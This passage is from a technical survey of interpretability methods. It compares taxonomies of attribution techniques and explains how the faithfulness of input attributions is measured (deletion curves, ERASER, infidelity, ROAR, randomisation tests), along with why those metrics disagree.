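| Perturbation | Erasing parts of the input | Retraining without one example | Path patching (patching particular connections) |
| Gradients | Saliency maps | Influence functions | Attribution patching |
| Linear approximation | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

The methods in the bottom row are closely parallel. Like LIME, datamodels fit a linear model to the effects of random removals, but they remove parts of the training set and retrain the model being explained each time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the three groups differ mainly in perspective rather than technique.

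Because the techniques are shared, a reader who knows the weakness of one method can predict the weakness of its counterparts. For example, removing one item at a time misses interactions, whatever the items are. If either of two words is enough to produce an output, erasing one changes little. The same is true of two near-identical training documents and of attention heads, as with the backup heads in GPT-2 small's apple-sentence circuit. Shapley values, which SHAP uses, address this by averaging over many combinations, and researchers have adapted them to training examples and neurons. The computation required differs greatly between types of item, though. *n* items have 2ⁿ combinations, and for training examples each one means training the model again.

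The scheme covers only methods that assign scores for an output, so it has no natural place for a probe's accuracy, an SAE's dictionary, or a written description of what an attention head does.

### Sorting by rewriting or by causal question

Many mechanistic methods do not read the original model directly. Researchers first rewrite it in a form that is easier to understand, and then explain the rewritten version. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, sort methods by how closely the new version has to follow the old one:

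| Level | Example | What the rewritten version has to match | What the method cannot capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Post-hoc | Saliency maps | There is no rewriting | Differences between models that compute the same function in different ways |
| 1. Architectural | Attention heads | The model's own parts, unchanged | Units that cross the boundaries between parts or lie inside one |
| 2. Piecewise | Transcoders | Each part's behaviour | Patterns that span several parts |
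| 3. Global | Attribution graphs | Only the whole model's behaviour | What a particular original part does, without further assumptions |
| 4. Intrinsic | Weight-sparse transformers | Nothing, since researchers study a new model | How an existing model works |

A transcoder replaces one block of a model with a version in which only a few features are active at a time. An attribution graph shows how these features influence one another and the output. A weight-sparse transformer is a language model trained from scratch with most of its connections set to zero.

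Level 2 requires *d*(*f*, *R*(*f*)) ≤ ε for every part *f*, where *R*(*f*) is the rewritten version of the part, *d* measures the difference in behaviour and ε is the permitted error. Level 3 requires this only for the model as a whole, which gives researchers more freedom to find natural units but makes it harder to trace those units back to the original.

Gauderis and colleagues want to rewrite models so that they take fewer bits to describe, and they illustrate this with a tiny classifier that identifies an animal and its colour. Describing it as a single block takes 2,096 bits. A version with separate but entangled parts takes 1,824, and cutting the connection that entangles them reduces this to 1,744. They acknowledge that the shortest description may leave parts that are harder for people to interpret.

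The levels predict a method's blind spots better than the other schemes do, because most of the blind spots follow from the levels' definitions. For example, a saliency map based only on a model's input-output function cannot distinguish two models that compute the same function. But the levels do not indicate how strong a method's evidence is. Plotting a head's attention and ablating that head both belong to level 1, although only the ablation tests what the head does.

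Karimi (2026), in *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, instead starts from the question somebody wants to answer. He divides questions into those about the data ("What?"), the model ("How?") and individual decisions ("Why?" or "Why not?"). He matches these to the three rungs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation" (observation, intervention and counterfactuals).

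The pneumonia model shows why it helps to separate these questions, since a correct answer to one can be a wrong answer to another. The question about the data is why patients with asthma died less often. The question about the model is how its predictions change with the asthma input. The question about a decision is whether one patient's predicted risk would have been higher without asthma.

Karimi's categories help a reader predict what kind of evidence an answer needs, but they are too broad to reveal much about a particular method. LIME, saliency maps and mechanistic interpretability all fall under "How?". He calls mechanistic interpretability a successful and exact case of causal discovery on the model's computation graph. This seems too generous, because researchers already know that graph from the architecture. They still lack a way to group its billions of nodes into a few variables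 that people can understand, and Karimi agrees that they urgently need one.

### A difference of method or of community?

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in 2020, in a series of articles by OpenAI researchers about image classifiers. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that he wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from the use of saliency maps, which then dominated interpretability research in computer vision and were attracting growing scepticism.

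The case for a merely social divide is that when this group turned to language models in 2021, researchers in natural language processing had been studying the models' internals since at least 2016. Those researchers had already used probes, analysed individual neurons and tested some of their findings with interventions. Saphra and Wiegreffe therefore argue that the newcomers continued an existing field and brought a different culture to it. Until mid-2023 the newcomers published mostly on blogs and forums that many established researchers did not read. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) also describes a clash between the two communities, and notes that researchers now often class probing as mechanistic although it is older than the mechanistic movement.

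Attempts to separate mechanistic from non-mechanistic work by method produced some odd results. In a popular 2022 guide to the field, Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, classed activation patching as mechanistic. He credited the technique to the paper that introduced ROME, a method for editing facts in a model, but classed ROME itself as non-mechanistic. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, others had applied the technique to neural networks two years before ROME. The term "mechanistic" was meant to exclude gradient-based attribution, which has since returned as a mechanistic tool. The shared techniques that Zhang and colleagues found also suggest that it is hard to divide the work by method.

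But shared techniques do not always support the same conclusions. Erasing a word and ablating a head are both perturbations, yet if two models give the same output for every input, only the ablation can reveal that they work differently. Gauderis and colleagues call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. The rule "pick the name that occurs only once" could predict GPT-2 small's answers well without describing how the model reaches them. This difference does not depend on which research community someone belongs to.

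Both sides are partly right, because the methodological distinction is real but does not match the division between the communities. In 2018, for example, language researchers used a probe to modify a model's activations, which would meet both of Barez and colleagues' criteria. A study that only trains an SAE and labels its features would not meet them, even if it came from leading mechanistic interpretability researchers. People tend to class SAEs as mechanistic and probes as something else, perhaps more because of where each method became popular than because of the evidence it provides.

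The social divide has harmed the research. Critics of probing had shown that, without proper experimental design, probes could appear to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, and had called for interventions to check whether models use what probes find. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that SAEs inherit many of these problems, and that researchers are now repeating the old debates about correlation and causation. The label "mechanistic" has also become less informative. The mechanistic community attracts students and grants, which gives other interpretability researchers a reason to adopt its name without changing their methods.

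## How is the faithfulness of an input attribution measured?

Most tests of an input attribution change parts of the input and check whether the model's output changes as the attribution implies. For an input with *n* parts, the attribution is a list of scores, φ₁ to φₙ. If the scores are faithful, removing a high-scoring part should change the output much more than removing a low-scoring part. The tests differ in which parts they remove and what they replace them with. Some check only the order of the scores, while others also check their size.

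### Deletion and insertion curves

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the best-known test of this kind for images. Researchers had often compared heatmaps with outlines that people had drawn around objects. That comparison would penalise a heatmap for correctly showing that a classifier recognises a car partly by the road beneath it.

The deletion test uses only the model. It ranks the pixels from highest score to lowest and sets them to zero in batches until the image is blank. After each batch, it records the probability the model gives to the class it originally predicted. The deletion score is the area under the curve of these probabilities, and a lower score is better.

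Suppose a model has four input features and its score for the predicted class starts at 1.0. Two attribution methods rank the features differently:

| Features removed | Score with order A | Score with order B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If *f* is the model's score and *x*⁽ᵏ⁾ is the input without its *k* highest-ranked features, the mean drop is

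(1/*n*) Σₖ [*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*⁽ᵏ⁾)], for *k* = 1 to *n*.

The mean drop is (0.1 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.9)/4 = 0.60 for order A and (0.5 + 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.9)/4 = 0.725 for order B, so order B ranks the features better. A larger mean drop corresponds to a smaller area under the curve.

The insertion test works in the opposite direction, starting from an empty or blurred image and adding pixels from the highest attribution score to the lowest. A faster rise in the model's score indicates a better attribution. Petsiuk and colleagues found that the starting image matters. On a plain background, for example, the classifier might confidently identify an oval patch as a balloon. They therefore started insertion from a blurred image, which leaves fewer sharp edges. They did not use blurring for deletion, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

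On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, RISE, a method introduced in the same paper as the deletion and insertion tests, scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion. LIME scored 0.122 and 0.694. RISE estimates importance by masking random parts of the image and averaging the masks, weighted by the model's output. This procedure resembles the two tests, which may have helped RISE score best on them.

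*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) also reports that deletion favours heatmaps that pick out small regions sharply, while insertion favours more spread-out ones. The paper prefers deletion because its first and most important steps stay close to the original image. Both curves are still in use, and a July 2026 reporting checklist, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, includes them.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

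DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, developed similar measures for text. ERASER is a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the words or sentences that support the right answer. An explanation in this setting is a "rationale", a set *r* of words taken from the input *x*. If *m*(*x*) is the probability that the model gives to its predicted class, then

comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)

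sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r* alone).

Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to a film review being positive. The probability falls to 30% without the highlighted words, and to 85% with only those words. Comprehensiveness is the first drop, 0.60, which is good because it shows that the prediction depended on those words. Sufficiency is the second drop, 0.05. Despite the name, a lower sufficiency score is better, because a small drop means the highlighted words were almost enough by themselves.

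Many methods give every word a score instead of selecting a set. DeYoung and colleagues therefore take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and average the results, much as in the deletion example. They call this average the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). They also report it for random scores, which gives the other numbers a reference point. These are some of their results for film reviews and for FEVER, a fact-checking dataset:

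| Word scores from | Reviews: comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Reviews: sufficiency (lower is better) | FEVER: comprehensiveness | FEVER: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.037 | 0.122 |
| Gradients | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.136 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.212 | 0.014 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.034 | 0.122 |

LIME did best on all four measures. On FEVER, attention weights were hardly better than random scores, which would not be obvious without the last row.

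ERASER also measures how well the scores agree with the words that people marked, which can differ greatly from how faithful the scores are. In one dataset, the model has to determine what a medical article reports about a treatment. Attention weights matched the human markings far better than random scores did (0.506 against 0.014, where 1 is perfect), but their comprehensiveness was −0.002, about the same as random, so they were plausible but not faithful. But the model was poor at this task, and DeYoung and colleagues note that all orderings tend to score alike on poor models.

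These results are from 2019 and concern small classifiers, but researchers still use the two formulas. DeYoung and colleagues said that how to measure faithfulness was an open question, and described their leaderboard as a "results board" that favours no single metric.

### Infidelity and faithfulness correlation

Deletion tests and ERASER's averages depend only on the order of the scores, so multiplying every score by ten would change nothing. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, also tests their size. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write it as

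infidelity = E[(Σᵢ φᵢ*I*ᵢ − [*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*)])²].

*s* is the model's score, *I* is a random change to the input, and *I*ᵢ is the amount subtracted from feature *i*. The first term is the drop in score that the attribution predicts, and the part in square brackets is the actual drop. Infidelity is the average squared difference between them, so lower is better.

Faithfulness correlation, which Bhatt, Weller and Moura proposed in 2020, is more lenient. It removes random subsets *S* of the features and computes the Pearson correlation

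corr(Σ φᵢ for *i* in *S*, *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *S*)).

A correlation of 1 means that the predicted and observed drops rise and fall together perfectly, whatever their scale.

Suppose three yes-or-no features are all present and an attribution gives them scores of 3, 2 and 1. Removing them in pairs lowers the model's score by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, while the attribution predicts drops of 5, 4 and 3. The correlation between predicted and actual drops is 1, but infidelity is (4.5² + 3.6² + 2.7²)/3 = 13.5. If the attribution scores were 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the correlation would still be 1 and infidelity would be zero. Correlation may be enough for finding which features matter most, but predicting the effect of a change requires scores on the right scale.

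Both formulas add up the scores of separate features, so they penalise any attribution when features work in combination. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives the example of a fact-checking model that compares a claim with a piece of evidence. The name "Rodney" matters because it occurs in both, and separate scores for the two occurrences cannot express this. Shanklin and colleagues also show that infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

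### The out-of-distribution objection

The main objection to all these tests is that an input with parts removed may be "out of distribution", meaning unlike anything the model was trained on. If so, the output may change because the input is strange, even if the missing parts were unimportant.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) showed that a classifier can lose most of its accuracy on altered images because it was not trained on them. A ResNet-50 identified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New classifiers trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so the photographs still contained most of the information needed for the task, which the original model could not use.

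A steep deletion curve is therefore weak evidence by itself. Comparing a method with a random order, as ERASER does, helps somewhat because both produce damaged inputs. But it does not solve the problem if one order produces stranger inputs than the other. For example, removing an oval region leaves a very different image from removing scattered pixels.

The tests still measure how the model responds to a damaged input, which may matter to someone who wants to know how it handles missing data. The objection applies when researchers treat that response as a measure of what the model used in the undamaged input.

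### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' solution is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets. They then replace the highest-scoring 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour, train a new model from scratch on the altered training set and measure its accuracy on the altered test set. They repeat this with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of pixels. If the attribution found the important pixels, the new model should have low accuracy, even though it was trained on images altered in the same way.

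The results were bad for the most popular methods. These are the accuracies on ImageNet after removal of 90% of the pixels:

| Source of the ranking | Accuracy after retraining (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.53% |
| Edge filter | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided Backprop | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, applied to gradients | 11.09% |
| VarGrad, applied to gradients | 10.41% |

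The edge filter highlights outlines without using the model, yet it beat three methods that do use it. (Guided Backprop is a gradient method that discards negative values as gradients pass back through the network.) The two methods that clearly did best compute gradients for 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of these gradients, and VarGrad takes their variance. Squaring alone made the basic methods only slightly better than random, so it does not explain why these two did better.

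ROAR avoids much of the problem of unfamiliar inputs by training a new model on the altered data, but it therefore tests a different model from the one being explained. Its score shows whether the new model can still predict the correct label from what remains. If two regions of an image are equally informative, removing one may not lower the accuracy, even if the original model relied on it entirely. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, so they test several levels of removal.

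An artificial example from Hooker and colleagues shows the difference between asking which features are informative about the label and asking which ones the model used. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and ranked the 12 uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed these features, so the worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until all 12 were gone. Hooker and colleagues treat this as a success for ROAR. But all 16 features also contained noise from a common source, so a linear model could use the 12 uninformative features to cancel out noise in the other four. The original model may therefore have depended on those 12. If so, ROAR correctly identified which features are informative about the label, while the test without retraining came closer to measuring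 what the model used.

Retraining also takes a lot of compute. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets and trained five models on each, which would be impractical with a large language model.

Later work has made ROAR's rankings look less reliable. In a 2021 experiment on small images, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* found that smoothing an attribution map improved its ROAR score. Song, Cha and Seo studied this more systematically in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023; workshop version 2026). They blurred attribution maps without using the model or the data, so the blurring could not add information about the model. It still improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another simple smoothing operation did so in 74.

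The cause seems to be the shape of the removed regions. When Song and colleagues removed half of the pixels in bird photographs at random, retrained models still reached 71% accuracy, because a model can guess a missing pixel from its neighbours. When they instead removed a single random rectangle of the same total size, which can hide the whole bird, accuracy fell to 28%. Across the attribution methods they tested, the smoothness of the maps accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed.

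This casts doubt on the two top methods in the 2018 results, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that these two seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed more scattered pixels. Part of their advantage may therefore come from the shape of what they remove. Random blocks would be a better control than a random ranking of scattered pixels, which is too weak to rule this out. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the smoothness of each map along with its ROAR score, rather than abandoning ROAR.

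### Realistic replacements and training with gaps

Another response to the objection is to replace the removed pixels with realistic values. ROAD ("remove and debias"), which Rong and colleagues introduced in 2022, estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise. According to a 2023 survey, *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, this avoids retraining and so saves 99% of the computation. The survey also describes an inconsistency that ROAD was meant to fix, in which the ranking of attribution methods depended on whether the most or the least important pixels were removed first.

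ROAD has not solved the problem of shape, though. In Song and colleagues' experiments, blurring improved ROAD scores in 78 of 81 comparisons.

The better a realistic replacement fits its surroundings, the more of the missing information it may bring back. For example, a patch of plausible fur in place of a dog's ear still suggests a dog. If researchers instead insert something realistic but different, they measure the effect of that particular swap. They face the same choice when they alter sentences for activation patching.

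Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, deal with the problem during training instead. Their model, Steerling-8B, learns to restore missing words. For each training text, the procedure picks a noise level *t* between 0 and 1 and replaces each token with a special mask token with probability *t*. If *M* is the set of masked positions and *x*ₜ the masked text, training minimises the average of

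(1/|*M*|) Σ −log *p*(*x*ⁱ | *x*ₜ), for positions *i* in *M*.

The model therefore trains on texts with anywhere from a few words to all of them masked, and it learns to treat a mask as an absence of information at that position. When researchers later mask a word to test an attribution, the resulting input resembles the model's training data.

This is the most direct answer to the objection, since it changes neither the model under test nor the meaning of "removed". But it works only for models trained this way, so it doesn't help anyone who needs to explain an existing model. The tradeoff may be acceptable for new models, since Steerling-8B performs within about 10% of similar-sized open models on average across benchmarks, and those models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

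Training a model on randomly masked text may also leave some test inputs unlike the training data, because random masking rarely hides exactly the most informative words of a long text and leaves everything else, as an attribution test does. This training also doesn't help when two words carry the same information.

### The model-randomisation test

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) changed the model instead of the input. If a heatmap reflects what a model has learned, it should change when random numbers replace the learned parameters. They randomised the layers of image classifiers cumulatively, from the output back towards the input, and compared the heatmap at each step with the original. In a separate experiment, they randomised each layer on its own and kept the learned parameters in the others.

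They also ran a version of the test on the data. They shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a shoe might be labelled "shirt", and trained a model until it had memorised more than 95% of them. A heatmap that looks the same for this model as for a normal one can't be explaining the relationship between images and labels.

Plain gradients and GradCAM, which combines gradients with the activations of a late layer, both passed. Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM, its hybrid with GradCAM, failed the model test because their heatmaps hardly changed even when every parameter was random. Adebayo and colleagues note that these heatmaps look much like the output of an edge detector, which may be why people had found them convincing.

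After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, a bird was still recognisable in the heatmaps from Integrated Gradients and from a simpler method that multiplies the gradient by the input. The ranking of pixels by absolute score also stayed similar. But when the researchers kept each score's sign, the correlation with the original fell to zero almost immediately.

The test became popular, and some researchers proposed discarding the methods that failed it. Several later papers argued that this was too strong. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Yona and Greenfeld showed that the result depends on the task. They built images containing two objects and trained one model to identify the first object and another to identify the second, so a good heatmap would have to differ between the models. Guided Backprop and plain gradients both passed this version.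 *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that results can depend on how researchers generate the random parameters.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) made the most thorough criticism of the randomisation test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Guided Backprop does badly on that test, but it clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients when they blurred high-scoring regions. They found two reasons for the conflict.

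One is that the test rewards noise. Researchers often compare heatmaps using a similarity index called SSIM, which for two patches *A* and *B* contains the factor

(2σ_AB + *C*) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + *C*),

where σ_AB is their covariance, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and *C* is a small constant. If the heatmaps are pure noise, the covariance is about zero and so the similarity is very low. A method that ignored the model and returned random numbers would get an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which helps to explain why they do well.

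The other reason is that a randomised network keeps some of its behaviour. Randomising from the output backwards leaves the early layers intact for most of the test. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can, so a faithful heatmap should continue to ignore it. Regions with strong activations also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues prove that if one group of activations is at least ten times as strong as another group of the same size, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to a neuron with random weights. Some networks also have connections that skip layers, so randomising one layer may barely change the output.

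Binder and colleagues accept the premise of the randomisation test, that an explanation should depend on the model's parameters. They conclude that the test can show whether randomising those parameters affects a heatmap, but that it should not be used to rank the methods that pass.

Researchers still use the test in 2026, generally in this more limited way. *Playing the network backward* (2026) applies it without SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues. The choice of similarity measure can reverse the result. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised a network's last three layers and compared one method's heatmaps from before and after. Two measures gave similarities of about 0.99 and 1.00, which suggests that the heatmaps had not changed, but SSIM gave only about 0.5. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a medical image classifier's heatmaps from before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963,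 but their top 10% of patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would produce.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* and *GeoXplain* (2026), a study of a weather-forecasting model, both describe the randomisation test as necessary but not sufficient. However, failing the test seems to show that a heatmap is unfaithful only if the heatmap does not change at all when the whole network is randomised, since Binder and colleagues showed that a faithful heatmap can stay partly the same after partial randomisation. The test is most useful alongside removal tests, because each detects failures that the other misses. For example, random noise passes the randomisation test but does no better than chance in a deletion test, while an edge filter fails the randomisation test completely but did better than plain gradients in ROAR.

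## Why do faithfulness metrics disagree?

Faithfulness metrics disagree partly because they test different claims about a model, and partly because their scores depend on arbitrary details, such as the colour that replaces a removed pixel. Disagreement among metrics is a separate problem from disagreement among attribution methods, which often give different explanations of the same prediction. When two methods disagree, a user can choose the one that scores better on every metric, but has no obvious way to choose if the metrics conflict.

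### Disagreement among methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. Almost all of them thought the raw scores were not comparable, since LIME's coefficients and SHAP's contributions mean different things. They cared more about whether the methods picked the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

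Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. For two explanations *A* and *B*, feature agreement is the share of the top *k* features that they have in common:

|top*ₖ*(*A*) ∩ top*ₖ*(*B*)| / *k*.

Rank agreement counts only features that have the same rank in both explanations. If one explanation ranks income first, debt second and age third, and another ranks debt first, income second and age third, their feature agreement is 1 but their rank agreement is 1/3.

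One study compared six explanation methods on four datasets, two of them tabular, one of news articles and one of photographs. On the news articles, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words. On the photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored whole regions or single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP scores, had a rank correlation of 0.90 on regions. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, had a rank correlation of 0.001 on pixels.

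In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners chose between conflicting explanations of a model that predicts a defendant's risk of reoffending. They often chose a method because of its theory or recency, or because its explanation matched their intuition, which is a judgement of plausibility. Fourteen participants said they met such conflicts at work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and only two suggested using a metric.

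Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. For example, a gradient and a SHAP score measure different things. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more. That might make explanations less confusing, but it wouldn't show that they are faithful, because two methods can share an error.

### Disagreement among metrics

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed reliability tests from psychology. They reasoned that a metric must give consistent results to be valid, though a consistent metric can still measure the wrong thing. They used one image classifier, 10,000 small test images, four attribution methods and an edge detector that ignores the model. They scored the heatmaps in three ways: by removing pixels from most to least important, by removing them from least to most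 important, and by correlating each pixel's score with the effect of changing that pixel alone.

One test checks whether a metric ranks the methods in the same order on every image. It uses Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ,

where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement between images and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give 1 and random ones give about 0. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value that Tomsett and colleagues found was 0.48, which fell to 0.37 when they left out the edge detector.

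Even a perfect metric can have a low alpha, because a method may be faithful on some images and unfaithful on others, which changes the rankings. This less easily explains why different metrics disagree. When the researchers removed the most important pixels first, SHAP was best if they replaced pixels with random colours, and gradient-times-input was best if they used the average colour. When they removed the least important pixels first, the edge detector was among the best and gradient-times-input came last. The edge detector probably did well because it gives low scores to large areas of uniform colour, and painting over these with the average colour removes little information.

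Scores from changing single pixels correlated only weakly with scores from removing the most important pixels first (0.00 to 0.34, depending on the attribution method). Even when the researchers kept the same metric and changed only the replacement colour, the scores correlated at 0.57 to 0.77. They caution that tests on one model show only that metrics *can* be unreliable.

In *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023) found similar problems with tabular data. They started with correct explanations of a simple model and shuffled a growing share of them among the inputs, so a good metric should have given steadily worse scores. Of three metrics, only the one based on a removal curve did. One of the two that failed was the prediction gap on important features (PGI), which slightly alters the top *k* features and measures how much the output changes.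 On a dataset of spam emails, one version of Integrated Gradients had the best PGI score for *k* up to 11, another for *k* from 12 to 41, and a third for larger *k*.

Faithfulness metrics also disagree about explanations that language models write in words. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning* (2026) compared two pass-or-fail tests of faithfulness on the ECQA question set. Averaged over four models, the tests gave opposite verdicts in 48% of cases. One test was more lenient, but this only partly explains the disagreement. Of an average of 150 disagreements per model, the lenient test passed an explanation that the other failed in 104, but it failed one that the other passed in 46.

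### A reversal without a mistake

Two metrics can rank explanations in opposite orders even if both work exactly as intended. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 1.0 for "positive" to the review "hardly a dull moment, and a good cast". One explanation highlights "hardly" and another highlights "good":

| Highlighted word | Score without it | Score with it alone | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
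|---|---|---|---|---|
| hardly | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| good | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

"Hardly" scores higher on comprehensiveness because the prediction does not hold without it. "Good" scores higher on sufficiency because it supports the prediction by itself, while "hardly" means little without the words that follow.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals can happen even in a model whose score never falls when a feature is added, so erratic model behaviour can't be the cause.

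To locate the differences between metrics, they write each one in the same form, which they call the faithfulness functional:

Faith(*e*) = 𝒜 over ω ~ ν of ℓ(ω).

*e* is the explanation. Each comparison ω, drawn from the distribution ν, pairs the original input *x* with an altered input *x*′. The rule ℓ assigns a value to the model's scores for these two inputs, and 𝒜 combines the values into one number, with higher numbers better. For "hardly", comprehensiveness uses a single comparison, between the original text and the text without the word, which gives 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. Sufficiency compares the original text with the word alone and reverses the sign, which gives 0.1 − 1.0 = −0.9.

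Shanklin and colleagues rebuilt eight metrics in this way, and each rebuilt version ranks explanations exactly as the original does:

| Metric | Altered input | Assessment | Combined by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random change to the input | Minus the squared error of the predicted drop | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random set of features replaced | Actual drop, paired with the summed attribution scores | Correlation |
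| Comprehensiveness | Highlighted words removed | Drop in score | Mean |
| AOPC | Growing sets of top features replaced | Drop in score | Mean |
| PGI | Top features slightly altered | Size of the change | Mean |
| Sufficiency | Only highlighted words kept | Minus the drop in score | Mean |
| Insertion | Growing sets of top pixels restored to a blurred image | Score | Mean |
| PGU | All except the top features slightly altered | Minus the size of the change | Mean |

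The first two metrics measure whether attribution scores match changes in the output. Comprehensiveness, AOPC and PGI measure whether the output depends on the chosen features, and the last three measure whether those features are enough to produce it.

### Is faithfulness incompletely specified?

Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible sources of disagreement. People may have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, they may share one idea but fill in its details differently, or they may be measuring the same quantity with different errors. The paper argues for the second, that faithfulness is a shared but incompletely specified requirement.

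All eight metrics judge an explanation by the model's scores on altered inputs, but arguably each defines a different quantity. Their shared method is weaker evidence of a common idea than it seems, because the functional only admits metrics of that kind. It excludes ROAR, which retrains the model, and tests of whether an explanation matches the model's internal steps. Gauderis and colleagues' distinction between behavioural and explanatory faithfulness seems to reflect a real dispute about the concept. Shanklin and colleagues do limit their conclusion to attributions and highlighted features.

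Their stronger argument is that an explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and a highlighted word does not. Highlighting a word could mean that the prediction depends on it or that the word alone would be enough to produce it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that interpretability claims must be falsifiable, which is impossible until someone says what the claim is.

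In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) called the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete". They studied systems in which one component selects words from a text and another makes a prediction from those words alone. Researchers usually consider the selected words a faithful explanation because the second component receives no other input. But the first component could make the decision itself and encode it in which words it selects, for example by selecting words near the beginning of the text for "positive" and near the end for "negative".

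Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether a system could encode its decision in the positions of the words it selects as an explanation. They trained a classifier on only those positions, and on film reviews it predicted one system's decisions with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. This doesn't prove that the system used such a code, but the usual definition of faithfulness would allow it. They therefore require an explanation to match the behaviour that people will infer from it, as well as the steps the system actually took.

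Other researchers blame the metrics. In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) tested four fidelity metrics on decision trees, whose correct explanations they considered known. Even the best metric was 30% away from the value it should give a perfect explanation. They concluded that current metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

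However, their "perfect" explanation depends on a choice about what importance means. It marks every pixel the tree checks on the way to its prediction and weights each one by how mixed the training examples were at that point. Suppose the tree checks a pixel but both branches lead to the same prediction. The explanation would still give the pixel a positive score, and a metric that tests whether changing a pixel changes the output would correctly penalise that score.

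PGI's failure in Barr and colleagues' experiment may have a similar cause. In their simple model, the correct score for a feature was its weight multiplied by its value. But slightly altering a feature changes the model's output in proportion to the feature's weight, regardless of its value. PGI may therefore have tested how sensitive the output was to each feature, while the correct scores measured how much each feature contributed to the output.

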